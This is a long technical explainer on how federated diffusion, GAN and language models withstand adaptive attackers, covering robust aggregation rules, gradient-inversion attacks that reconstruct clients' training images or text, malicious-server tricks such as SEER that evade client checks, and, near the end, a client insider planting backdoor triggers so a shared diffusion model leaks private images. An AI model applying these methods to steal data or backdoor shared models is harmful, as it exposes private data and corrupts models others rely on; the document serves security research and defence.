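# How federated generative models hold up against adaptive attackers

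## How generative models are trained together and what makes an attacker adaptive

In federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends an update to a server. The update is either the new weights or the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to fit the client's data better. The server combines the updates and sends out the new shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones. Hospitals have since used it on patient records, and banks have used it to detect fraud. It is now also used to train generative models, including diffusion models and GANs that produce images and language models that produce text.

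Raw data never reaches the server, but the clients still have to trust the server and one another. A dishonest server may try to infer private data from the updates, and a dishonest client may send updates that corrupt the model for everyone. Defences exist against both, and the hard test for any of them is an adaptive attacker, who chooses or changes the attack in response to the defence.

### One round of training

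McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, described the procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg, that is still the most common one according to a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. A round begins when the server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own data and arrives at its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$, which it returns. The server then takes an average, weighted by the amount of data:

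$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. A client with 300 of 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.3. The cycle then repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Averaging the weights of unrelated neural networks doesn't work, but it can work when the networks start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks and got a bad result when the networks had started from different random weights, but when both had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg relies on this, since every client in a round starts from $w_t$. If each client takes a single step, averaging weights amounts to averaging gradients, so the literature often treats the two as interchangeable.

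Client datasets also differ. One person's photographs do not represent everyone's, and one hospital may see diseases that another never does. Such data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), so honest updates point in different directions too. Most of the difficulty defences have with adaptive attackers stems from this variation among honest updates.

**Diffusion models.** Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe that federated versions copy. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

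$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The fixed number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is a faintly grainy picture and $x_{1000}$ is practically static. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise, and training reduces the squared error

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2 .$$

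To make a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Because $x_t$ is known, the noise and the clean image determine each other, and *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows by substitution that learning to predict one is equivalent to learning to predict the other. *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated version in which a client sends the gradient of this loss on its own images. Either the client draws $t$ and $\epsilon$ privately, or the server draws them and sends them with the model, in which case the server knows everything in the mixture except the image.

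**GANs.** A generative adversarial network pairs a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into images, with a discriminator $D$, which scores how likely an image is to be real. The two play a game over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between the generator and the discriminator. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, in the ideal case, training converges when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator assigns every image a probability of one half; with real neural networks, the usual conditions for convergence do not hold. Practitioners also tend to change the generator's objective. Early in training, generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, and *Generative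 Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) reports that maximising $\log D(G(z))$ works better at that stage. A client in a federated GAN sends updates for the generator, the discriminator or both, depending on the design. Only the discriminator handles real images directly, which is one reason some designs keep it on the client.

Language models go through the same rounds, but the client often sends a LoRA update, a small set of added weights that it trains instead of the whole model.

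### Reading updates and writing them

The server holds the shared model in every round, including the finished version, but it has no training data. It can also inspect each client's update separately, unless the clients use secure aggregation (cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates). The server is usually assumed to be honest but curious, meaning that it runs the protocol correctly but studies whatever passes through it. *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at TU Delft, assumes this kind of server throughout. An actively malicious server could also tamper with the model it sends out.

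How much an update reveals about a client's data depends on the model. McMahan and colleagues noted an extreme case in 2016. If a text model has one input per vocabulary word and the client sends its total gradient, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. The leak is less obvious with image generators, but a server can still recover training pictures from their updates.

A client sees less than that, just its own data and the shared model, and normally none of the other clients' updates. But it can do more, because it fully controls what it contributes. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), a malicious participant can replace its update, change the loss function, learning rate or number of local passes, and coordinate with other participants. Data poisoning uses false training data, while model poisoning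 edits the update itself. Model poisoning is strictly more powerful, because the attacker can directly write any update that false data could produce.

A client can also learn from the shared model, which it receives repeatedly during training. It can subtract one round's model from the next to see how the model changed, then use its knowledge of its own contribution to estimate what the other clients sent.

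### Three attackers and one small server

Suppose five clients each send a server one number per round. The server discards the value furthest from the median and averages the other four. In every round, four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The fifth client is controlled by an attacker who wants the server's result to be as high as possible.

A **static attacker** chooses its attack before training and never changes it. A **defence-aware attacker** knows the defence's rule and roughly knows the honest participants' values. A **feedback-driven attacker** knows neither and watches the shared result.

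| Attacker | Sends | Server discards | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Defence-aware | 1.39 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Feedback-driven, round 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Feedback-driven, round 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Feedback-driven, round 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| Feedback-driven, round 4 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Feedback-driven, round 5 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Feedback-driven, round 6 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 1.15 |

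Against the static attacker the rule works perfectly. Plain averaging would have given 2.8.

The defence-aware attacker calculates how high a value it can submit. Any value above 1.1 leaves the median at 1.1, and the honest value furthest from the median is 0.8, at a distance of 0.3. The server therefore keeps the attacker's value if it is below 1.4 and discards an honest client's instead. The feedback-driven attacker finds the same limit by trial. Lowering its value from 10 to 2 doesn't change the average, which suggests that the server is ignoring it. At 1.3 the average moves. The attacker then gets close to 1.4 in three more rounds by repeatedly halving the gap between the last value that worked and the last that failed.

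Real feedback is much noisier than in this example because honest updates change from round to round, the server samples different clients, and an update has millions of coordinates. But the attacker's gain still depends on how much the honest clients differ. If their values had been spread a tenth as widely, at 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.02, the attacker's highest surviving value would have been just under 1.04, and the average would have risen by only 0.015 instead of 0.15.

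*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses "adaptive" more loosely, applying it to data poisoning in which corrupted clients change their data each round depending on the current model. Such clients are adaptive in the sense used here only if they are probing the defence, not if they are simply updating their poisoned data as the model changes. Attackers can also move between categories over time. Raj P V and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts with little knowledge can approach complete knowledge over successive rounds.

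### What servers do instead of averaging

Averaging does not protect against a malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that under any fixed weighted sum, a single client that knows the other updates can force any result it likes. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything.) The client subtracts everyone else's contribution from its target and rescales the remainder. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that tolerates some bad updates, and each such rule relies on an assumption about the good ones.

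**Krum**, from the same paper, keeps only the update with the lowest score. With $n$ clients, of whom up to $f$ may be malicious, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. Counting only near neighbours blocks an attack on the more obvious rule of choosing the update closest to all the others, in which a few attackers send remote values to shift the centre and another attacker submits an update at the new centre. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$ and honest updates drawn independently from one distribution, centred on the true gradient, with a spread that is small relative to the gradient's length.

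The attackers in that 2017 proof already know the rule, see the honest updates and collude, so defence-aware attackers have been part of the theory from the start. The proof's weakness is its condition on the honest clients, which non-IID data violates. Even with IID data, the condition gets harder to meet late in training, because the gradients shrink and the scatter among them may not shrink as well.

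**Multi-Krum** averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners preferred it for years without a proof, until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied the first one. Their yardstick is a worst-case ratio:

$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\|\text{output} - \text{honest mean}\|^2}{\text{variance of the honest updates}}$$

When one client in five is malicious, their formulas put this ratio between 1.33 and about 4.4 for Multi-Krum that keeps $n-f$ updates, and at no more than about 7.8 for Krum. No rule can guarantee a ratio below one third. (In the five-client example above, the ratio was 0.9, which is 0.15 squared divided by an honest variance of 0.025.) These guarantees are relative to the honest variance, so the displacement they permit grows as the honest clients disagree more.

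The **coordinate-wise median** and the **trimmed mean** treat each model weight separately. The server either takes the median of the clients' values for that weight, or drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved near-optimal error rates for both methods, assuming that all honest data come from one distribution and that gradients have bounded variance and well-behaved tails. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the worst-case error without the tail assumption at $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of weights. That factor is a thousand for a model with a million weights, and image generators are usually far larger.

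The **geometric median** is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates,

$$\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k \,\|z - w_k\| ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of client $k$. Distances enter unsquared, so one remote update has limited pull. Pillutla and colleagues built their RFA algorithm on it. The rule withstands corruption of anything under half the total weight, in the sense that its output stays within a fixed multiple of the distance from the ideal weights to the furthest honest update; with a fifth of the weight corrupted, the multiple is about 2.7. RFA also runs on top of secure aggregation, at three times the communication cost, provided that corrupted clients still follow the protocol during the aggregation itself. Its convergence proof covers simple regression with identically distributed data, some way from a diffusion model shared among hospitals.

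**FoolsGold** relies on nearly the opposite assumption about honest clients, that their updates will differ because their data differ. It reduces the weight of updates that resemble each other too closely over many rounds, on the theory that one attacker running many fake clients will push them all in the same direction. This does not catch an attacker with only one client, because there are no similar updates to compare it with. A group of attackers that knows the rule can also avoid detection by dividing the attack among updates that look different.

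**Norm clipping** is the simplest of these defenses. The server shrinks any update longer than a set limit $c$, so with equal weights no client can move the average by more than $c/n$ in a round. This relies on honest updates being short and attacks needing long ones. Clipping does not restrict an update's direction, so a patient attacker can stay within the limit and push the same way round after round.

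Krum relies on honest updates being similar, while FoolsGold relies on them differing, and a server generally cannot know which is true of its clients. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that non-IID data undermine robust aggregation in general and make malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest but skewed ones.

### Why generators are harder to guard

A server defending a classifier can measure the model's accuracy on labelled examples it has set aside, and it has grounds to reject any update that lowers that accuracy. REFD, Huang's defence for federated classifiers, similarly uses the statistics of a model's predictions on reference data. Generators have no single measure like accuracy, because a request for an image of a bedroom or a face has countless acceptable answers.

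The training losses are poor substitutes. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every input may be facing a perfect generator, or it may be a bad discriminator. A diffusion model's loss depends on the timestep $t$ and noise $\epsilon$ the client drew, so the same image yields different gradients on different draws. This randomness adds to the spread in client updates that non-IID data already produce, and an attacker can exploit that spread against most of the rules above.

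The standard quality score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or **FID**. An image-recognition network turns a large batch of real images and a large batch of generated ones into lists of features, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

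A lower score is better. The score depends on the reference set as well as the model. Ho and colleagues reported a score of 3.17 for one model against its training images and 5.24 against test images. A server that cannot see the clients' data has to find its own reference set.

FID also describes a whole set of images, and a targeted attack may change very few of them. If one generated image in a hundred becomes a picture of the attacker's choosing, the mean of the features moves a hundredth of the distance towards that picture. Because the formula squares the shift, the first term rises by only a ten-thousandth of the squared distance. A backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger, can be even harder to detect. If the test batch does not include the trigger, FID may not register the backdoor at all. Checking updates one at a time also takes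 a lot of computation. With Ho and colleagues' original sampler, generating 10,000 test images at 1,000 steps each takes ten million passes through the network for one score, although newer samplers need far fewer steps.

The attack itself is measured separately. For planted behaviour, the usual measure is the **attack success rate**, the share of tests in which the attacker's intended result appears. It is informative only alongside a quality score, because an attack that wrecks the whole model is easy to notice. For stolen images, the measure is **image error**, the difference between the reconstruction and the original, which Huang calculates in four ways. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between pixels. PSNR puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, $10\log_{10}(R^2/\text{MSE})$, where $R$ is the largest possible pixel value; on the common 0–255 scale, an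 MSE of 65 gives about 30 decibels. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. These measures can disagree. A sharp, plausible face of the wrong person may have a worse pixel error than a blur with the right colours, and it is not obvious which is the greater breach of privacy.

### The question that Huang left open

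Huang's dissertation, defended in March 2026, studied attacks by clients and by servers separately. The poisoning work concerned classifiers, while the work on diffusion models concerned an honest-but-curious server that reconstructs training images from the gradients it receives. The clients in the diffusion experiments used no defence for the server to adapt to. For future work, Huang proposed exploring the "robustness of these models against more complex and adaptive adversarial strategies". The candidate defence was differential privacy, which bounds how much one party's contribution can change the outcome, but Huang said it was unclear how to add it without severely harming the quality of the trained model.

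The proposal does not specify whether the adaptive attacker is the server or a client, and the two require different experiments. If clients clip their gradients or add noise to them, an adaptive server can account for this when reconstructing their data. An adaptive client must plant the behaviour it wants in the generator using updates that the aggregation rule will accept. In both cases, the open question is how much protection a defence still provides once the attacker knows it or has had enough training rounds to infer it.

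## A server that reconstructs training images from diffusion updates

Huang's attack on diffusion models, GIDM, is a form of gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from the gradient a client computed on it. A single neuron shows why this is possible. The neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds up the results and one more number, the bias. When a client trains on one image $x$, the gradient for the weights is $\delta x$ and the gradient for the bias is $\delta$, where $\delta$ is how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's output. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the image. For example, if the weight gradients are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20 and the bias gradient is 0.50, the three pixels were 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4.

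If the client trains on two images at once, the same division gives a weighted average of them. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that even a server that doesn't tamper with anything can recover some data this way.

The division doesn't work on the convolutional networks that process most images, so the server searches instead. It starts with a dummy image of random pixels and computes the gradient that this image would have produced in the shared model. Then it adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent, and repeats. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic study of these attacks, give a general form, which for one image with a known label is

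$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x'} \; \text{Dist}\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x'),\, g\big) + \alpha R(x')$$

Here $g$ is the client's gradient, $\ell$ is the training loss and $R$ is a penalty on implausible images, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ greatly. The first practical attack of this kind was Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), published in 2019 and aimed at classifiers. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have since extended the method to large batches, text and leakage that accumulates over many rounds.

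### Why diffusion training looks safer

A server reconstructing a classifier's training image also needs the image's label, but it can often infer the label from the gradient. A diffusion client's gradient also depends on the noise and the timestep, which the server doesn't know if the client draws them privately. Even the correct image then produces the wrong gradient if the server combines it with the wrong noise. This protection is a side effect of training, since a denoiser cannot learn without noise and nobody chose the amount with privacy in mind.

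The secret timestep has only 1,000 possible values, so a server could try them all, which would multiply its work by at most 1,000. The secret noise for a 128×128 colour image consists of 49,152 numbers, as many as the image itself.

The noise hides the image better at later timesteps. Under the standard schedule, the image enters the mixture at 28% of its original strength at step 500 and at 0.6% at step 1,000. A server that has estimated the mixture and the noise can recover the image by subtracting the noise and dividing by that strength. The division magnifies any error about 160 times at step 1,000 but hardly at all at the earliest steps. A client that trains for long enough will draw many early steps. Huang's experiments do not separate early draws from late ones, so they don't show how much the timestep matters in practice.

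In designs where the server draws the noise and timestep, none of this protection exists.

### How GIDM works

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server. It saves one client's gradient and the model the client used to compute it. When training ends, the server can use the finished generator to reconstruct training images from the saved gradient.

The server first searches among plausible images by adjusting the random input, or latent code, that it feeds to the finished generator, rather than adjusting pixels. The generator turns the code into an image, and the server computes the gradient that this image would have produced in the saved model, then changes the code to reduce the mismatch. If the model was trained on faces, even the first random code produces a face, but not the right one. In Huang's examples, the colours approached the original early in the search, while outlines such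 as the hair took much longer.

GIDM's generator makes the search easier because it turns almost any latent code into a plausible image and because it has learned from the clients' own data, which is closer to the target than any public dataset is likely to be. Earlier attacks on classifiers also used generators, usually ones trained on public data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which concerns inversion of LoRA updates to image classifiers, attributes those generators' advantage to their latent code, which typically has far fewer numbers than the image. That explanation does not apply to GIDM because its latent code is exactly as large as the image.

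The latent search produces an image close to the original, but hair, facial details and background still differ, even after 10,000 iterations. The server then adjusts the image's pixels directly, much as DLG would, but from a far better starting point. This second phase also takes less compute, because each iteration of the latent search has to run the generator's whole denoising chain of up to 1,000 steps.

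Throughout both phases, the server treats the noise and the timestep as further unknowns. It keeps a running guess at each of them and uses the same gradient mismatch to correct all three guesses:

- The image guess changes at every iteration.
- For the timestep, the server keeps a score for each of the 1,000 values and uses the value with the highest score.
- The noise guess changes only in alternate blocks of iterations and in small steps, so that it continues to look like a sample of Gaussian noise.

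This joint estimation overcomes the accidental defence because the client used its noise and timestep to compute the gradient, so the gradient carries information about them too. The gradient also contains far more numbers than the server has to estimate. A diffusion network with 50 million weights produces a gradient of 50 million numbers, while one 128×128 image with its noise and timestep has fewer than 100,000 unknowns.

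Huang tested whether the server needs to estimate both the timestep and the noise by leaving out each estimate in turn, using a face from the CelebA dataset. When the server fixed the timestep at a random value, the result was close to random pixels. When it fixed the noise instead, the result was clearly a face but lacked the original's details. Huang compares the timestep to the label in classification because it determines which denoising task the network is performing. If this one example is typical, the timestep matters more to the search than the noise does. A server could also find the timestep by brute force.

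### How good the reconstructions were

The 2024 preprint by Huang and colleagues contains the only tables of results. They attacked one client at a time, using celebrity faces from CelebA and bedrooms from LSUN-Bedroom, both at 128×128 pixels. For comparison, they adapted DLG and a 2020 successor, Inverting Gradients, to diffusion models. The server knew the noise and timestep in these tests. A separate test with private noise and timestep used 32×32 CIFAR images. Lower is better for MSE and LPIPS, and an SSIM of 1 means identical images.

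| Images | Noise and timestep | Attack | MSE | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 128×128 | Known | Better adapted attack | 0.016 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| CelebA, 128×128 | Known | GIDM, latent search only | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| CelebA, 128×128 | Known | GIDM, both phases | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| LSUN, 128×128 | Known | Better adapted attack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| LSUN, 128×128 | Known | GIDM, latent search only | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
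| LSUN, 128×128 | Known | GIDM, both phases | 0.00007 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR, 32×32 | Private | Better adapted attack | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR, 32×32 | Private | GIDM, joint estimation | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

With known noise, GIDM produced near copies of the training images, while the adapted attacks recovered little beyond the general colours. With private noise, GIDM's reconstructions were much worse. An MSE of 0.36 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.6, which is large whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. High-resolution images remained difficult to reconstruct in this setting, according to the preprint.

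The preprint's PSNR scores for the two 128×128 datasets, 79 and 90 decibels, seem too high. They match the formula with a maximum pixel value of 255, but the errors seem to be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapted attacks produced visibly bad images with an error of 0.016, which would be invisible on a 0–255 scale. With a maximum of 1, the scores would be about 31 and 41 decibels, which still indicate close copies.

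*GIDM* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, reports a stronger result, which the dissertation repeats. There the attack recovers 128×128 images without knowing the noise or timestep, and it beats adapted attacks that had both. However, the description of those adapted attacks is inconsistent. In one place they are given the true noise and timestep, and in another they draw random values and keep them fixed, which would have severely weakened them. The dissertation's concluding chapter adds to the confusion by describing a server that knows the noise and timestep. The evidence that a server can reconstruct 128×128 images is therefore good when it knows the noise and weaker when it does not.

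The attacked client's training was also unusually simple. In the published procedure, each client draws one image, one timestep and one noise sample per round and sends the resulting gradient. The preprint's formula is written for a batch, but its comparison attacks used a batch size of one, and the later versions do not state a batch size. A real client would more often train for many steps on batches of images, each with its own noise and timestep, and send only the final weights. A batch of 64 images at this resolution would have 6.3 million unknowns. The experiments did not test the joint search on a batch that large, or on an update that mixes many such batches.

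### Local steps and larger batches

Du and colleagues tested how well gradient inversion works under ordinary training conditions. They attacked image classifiers, so the numbers don't transfer directly to diffusion models, but the mechanisms should be similar.

The attack weakens quickly as clients take more local training steps. On CIFAR-10 with four images per client, reconstruction error (LPIPS) rose from 0.02 after one local step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Extra steps make reconstruction harder because the server sees only the total change in the weights, which combines gradients computed on slightly different models.

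An attacker could try to simulate those steps. Du and colleagues tested one attacker who knew the client's batch size and other training settings, and another who treated the whole update as a single step. After ten small batches, the informed attacker's error was 0.143 and the uninformed attacker's was 0.145. Knowing the client's procedure barely helped, and no other protection covered here did better against an attacker who modelled it. But the protection is a by-product of saving communication, much as the private noise is a by-product of denoising, and there is no proof that a better simulation would fail. The client's choice of optimiser may also help protect it. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) notes that existing search-based attacks can reverse only updates from plain gradient descent, which is rarely used to fine-tune language models.

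Larger batches help too. Du and colleagues found in tests that attacks worked well on images smaller than 64×64 in batches of fewer than 30. They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, at least one different batch produces exactly the same gradient, so no attacker can be certain of the original. For a diffusion model with 50 million weights and private noise, this limit would be about 500 images of 128×128 pixels, though practical attacks fail at much smaller batch sizes.

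A second gradient on the same data weakens this protection. In another chapter of the dissertation, Huang considered a client that uses the same images to train classifiers for two servers, which then collude. On handwritten digits, a single server could reconstruct batches of four but began to fail at eight, while the two servers together produced recognisable images from a batch of 64. A single server might gain a similar advantage by collecting updates from the same client over many rounds, although a diffusion client would draw fresh noise each time.

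The attack's success also depends on the model's design and how long it has been trained. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and succeeded only in the early rounds. On VGG-11, reconstruction consistently failed after about round 15. GIDM's diagrams pair a trained generator with an untrained model, and the gradients appear to come from the untrained one, which is easier to attack. But Du and colleagues also found that skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers, make inversion easier, and the U-Net architecture in standard diffusion models has many of them.

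### Noisy, pruned and compressed gradients

A client can also alter its gradient before sending it. Huang's collusion study tested four ways of doing this on CIFAR-100 images: adding Gaussian noise, clipping the gradient's length, sending only its largest entries (sparsification), and pruning the features from which the gradient is computed (Soteria). The table shows how many decibels of PSNR the two colluding servers gained over the best single-server attack in the same test.

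| Protection | Both servers train the same task | Servers train different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.6 | 0.5 |
| Clipping | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| Sparsification | 15.7 | 12.4 |
| Soteria | 16.5 | 15.1 |

Noise was the only protection that held up, and it did so only when the tasks differed. The colluding servers' advantage came from having more information about the same images, not from designing their method around any of these protections.

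Du and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about a single server. They simulated 100 clients and ran three attacks, one of them designed for altered gradients. In one test, rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped the attacks and lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. Most of the other alterations also worked, although the researchers treated an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable. Clipping did almost nothing, which makes sense because an attacker can compare the directions of gradients and ignore their length.

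Attackers have since begun to model the noise that clients add to their gradients. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, assume that this noise is Gaussian. An ordinary search then goes wrong because it looks for an image whose gradient matches the noise as well as the signal. Their attacker uses an unrelated, pre-trained diffusion model. At each denoising step, the attacker estimates the finished image, computes that image's gradient in the client's model and nudges the sample towards a better match with the client's gradient. The attacker blends this nudge with the diffusion model's ordinary random step, so the result stays smooth and does not reproduce the noise.

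The authors report better reconstructions from noisy gradients than earlier attacks produced, and they describe the defence as partly circumvented, though more noise still makes the reconstructions worse. Tests against older attacks therefore overstate how much privacy a given amount of noise provides. A client that wants a firm limit on privacy loss needs the formal guarantee of differential privacy, but that guarantee lowers the quality of a diffusion model, a problem that Huang left open.

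It is also hard to tell in advance which models leak most. Meng and colleagues propose a vulnerability score that rises when small changes in the image cause large changes in the gradient. Du and colleagues' measure implies the opposite, since they found attacks easier when the gradient changes smoothly and gently with the image. Both could be right, because a sensitive gradient is easier to distinguish from added noise, but without noise it may make the attacker's search less smooth.

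An attacker trying to recover text doesn't always need an approximate search, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and the server can test candidates one by one. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called DAGER that recovers entire batches of text exactly. If a batch has few enough tokens, the gradient of an attention layer contains only combinations of those tokens' internal representations, and the server can check which vocabulary entries fit. According to *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), DAGER also works with lightweight fine-tuning such as LoRA, whereas most attacks on text need small batches and access to all the parameters.

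*TIGER* (2026) notes that small numerical disturbances can disrupt exact tests of this kind, and warns that the tests' failure on compressed or noisy gradients may lead people to underestimate the risk. Larger batches are also becoming less of an obstacle. *SOMP* (2026) reports its biggest improvements over earlier text attacks on long sequences and larger batches.

### A server that alters the model

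So far the server has followed the protocol. A malicious server can also change the model before sending it out, so that the client's gradient reveals more.

The simplest version builds on the neuron at the start of this section. The server gives every neuron in a layer the same weights, which measure a property such as brightness, but different biases, so that each neuron responds only above its own brightness threshold. Suppose one neuron responds above 0.5 and the next above 0.6. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's removes the contribution of every image brighter than 0.6. If only one image falls between the two thresholds, the division from earlier recovers it exactly, however large the batch. But a client that inspects the model will see that all the neurons in the layer have identical weights.

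Other attacks suppress the gradients of all images except one. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) showed that clients can detect these too. For each layer, a client divides the length of the largest single-image gradient by the sum of the lengths of the others, and takes the highest ratio over all layers. With four images whose gradients have equal length, the ratio is one third. If the lengths are 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is about 33, and the client should skip the round.

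The same authors then built an attack, SEER, that passes this check. The server picks a secret property that usually singles out one image, such as being the brightest in the batch. Using data of its own, it trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. The first part of the decoder is a linear map $d$, and for a linear map the order of adding and mapping doesn't matter:

$$d\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big) = \sum_i d(g_i) \approx d(g_{\text{target}})$$

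Training pushes $d(g_i)$ towards zero for every image except the target, and the second part of the decoder turns what remains into a picture. All the images still contribute normally to the gradient that the client can inspect. The target is separated from the other images only when the server applies the secret map, which the client doesn't have.

SEER recovered an image from between 88% and 99% of CIFAR batches, including batches of 512. With secure aggregation over four or eight clients, it still succeeded in 41% to 53% of cases. In a comparison with earlier malicious-server attacks, neither of the two checks used detected any of SEER's successes, while the best earlier attack succeeded undetected in only 8% of batches. The server doesn't need data like the client's. A decoder trained on CIFAR-10's images of everyday objects recovered medical images of skin in 98% of batches.

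Garov and colleagues tested SEER only on classifiers, and there is reason to doubt that it would work as well on diffusion models. To single out the brightest image, the network must compare images within a batch, which batch normalisation does as a side effect. Standard diffusion networks use group normalisation, which handles each image separately, so the server would have to fix a brightness threshold in advance. The chance that exactly one image in a large batch passes it is about 37% at best. The client's private noise would make decoding harder still.

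### What a client can still detect

Carletti and colleagues examined four recent attacks, including SEER, and found that clients could detect them without any change to the training protocol. Clients can check for weight patterns that normal training would almost never produce. They can also check for unusual changes in the loss and gradients by comparing the model they receive with a saved copy of the one they last trained. A model that the server has optimised for stealing data may suddenly perform differently on the client's own images. A client joining for the first time can't make this comparison because it has no earlier copy.

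In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) go further, arguing that malicious-server attacks have inherent practical limits and that basic monitoring will often expose them. They also offer a check that clients can run before training, so that they never run a suspicious model on private data. But the attacks in both studies came before the checks. SEER's designers created it in response to the ways clients were detecting earlier attacks, and an attacker who knows the new checks could train the server's model to pass them as well. Garov and colleagues warn that attackers can easily adapt to improvised detection.

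A malicious server that draws the timesteps for diffusion training could keep choosing early ones, at which the image is barely noisy. Clients could detect this by checking whether the timesteps are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, or prevent it by insisting on drawing their own.

None of these checks would reveal GIDM, because the server sends out the correct model, follows the protocol and reconstructs the images later on its own computer. A client can only judge the risk beforehand, for example by attacking its own gradient before sending it. Even then, the client would not have the finished generator that the server will have when training ends.

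## A client that hides private images inside a shared diffusion model

Gradient inversion lets a server see data that clients kept from it. An insider at one of the clients can already see that client's data but needs a way to get it out. *DataStealing* (Gan, Miao and Yang, 2024) describes an employee at an organisation that blocks USB drives, restricts network access and disables copying and pasting. The organisation also takes part in training a shared diffusion model, so its computers send out a model update every round. The employee alters the local training so that the shared model memorises chosen private images and produces them only in response to secret inputs. When training ends and the server releases the model, the employee gets a copy elsewhere and enters the secret inputs to recover the images.

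In this scenario, the server is honest and runs the defence. The attacker controls one client's training code and updates, and knows how many clients take part, but doesn't need to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

### Triggers in the input noise

A diffusion model without text prompts has only one input, the random noise it starts from, so a trigger has to go into that noise. Two groups worked out how to do this at about the same time, and both called their attacks Trojans or backdoors.

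Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, changed the mixture on which the network trains. An ordinary training example mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$. For an image that the attacker wants to plant, TrojDiff blends a trigger picture $\delta$ into the noise:

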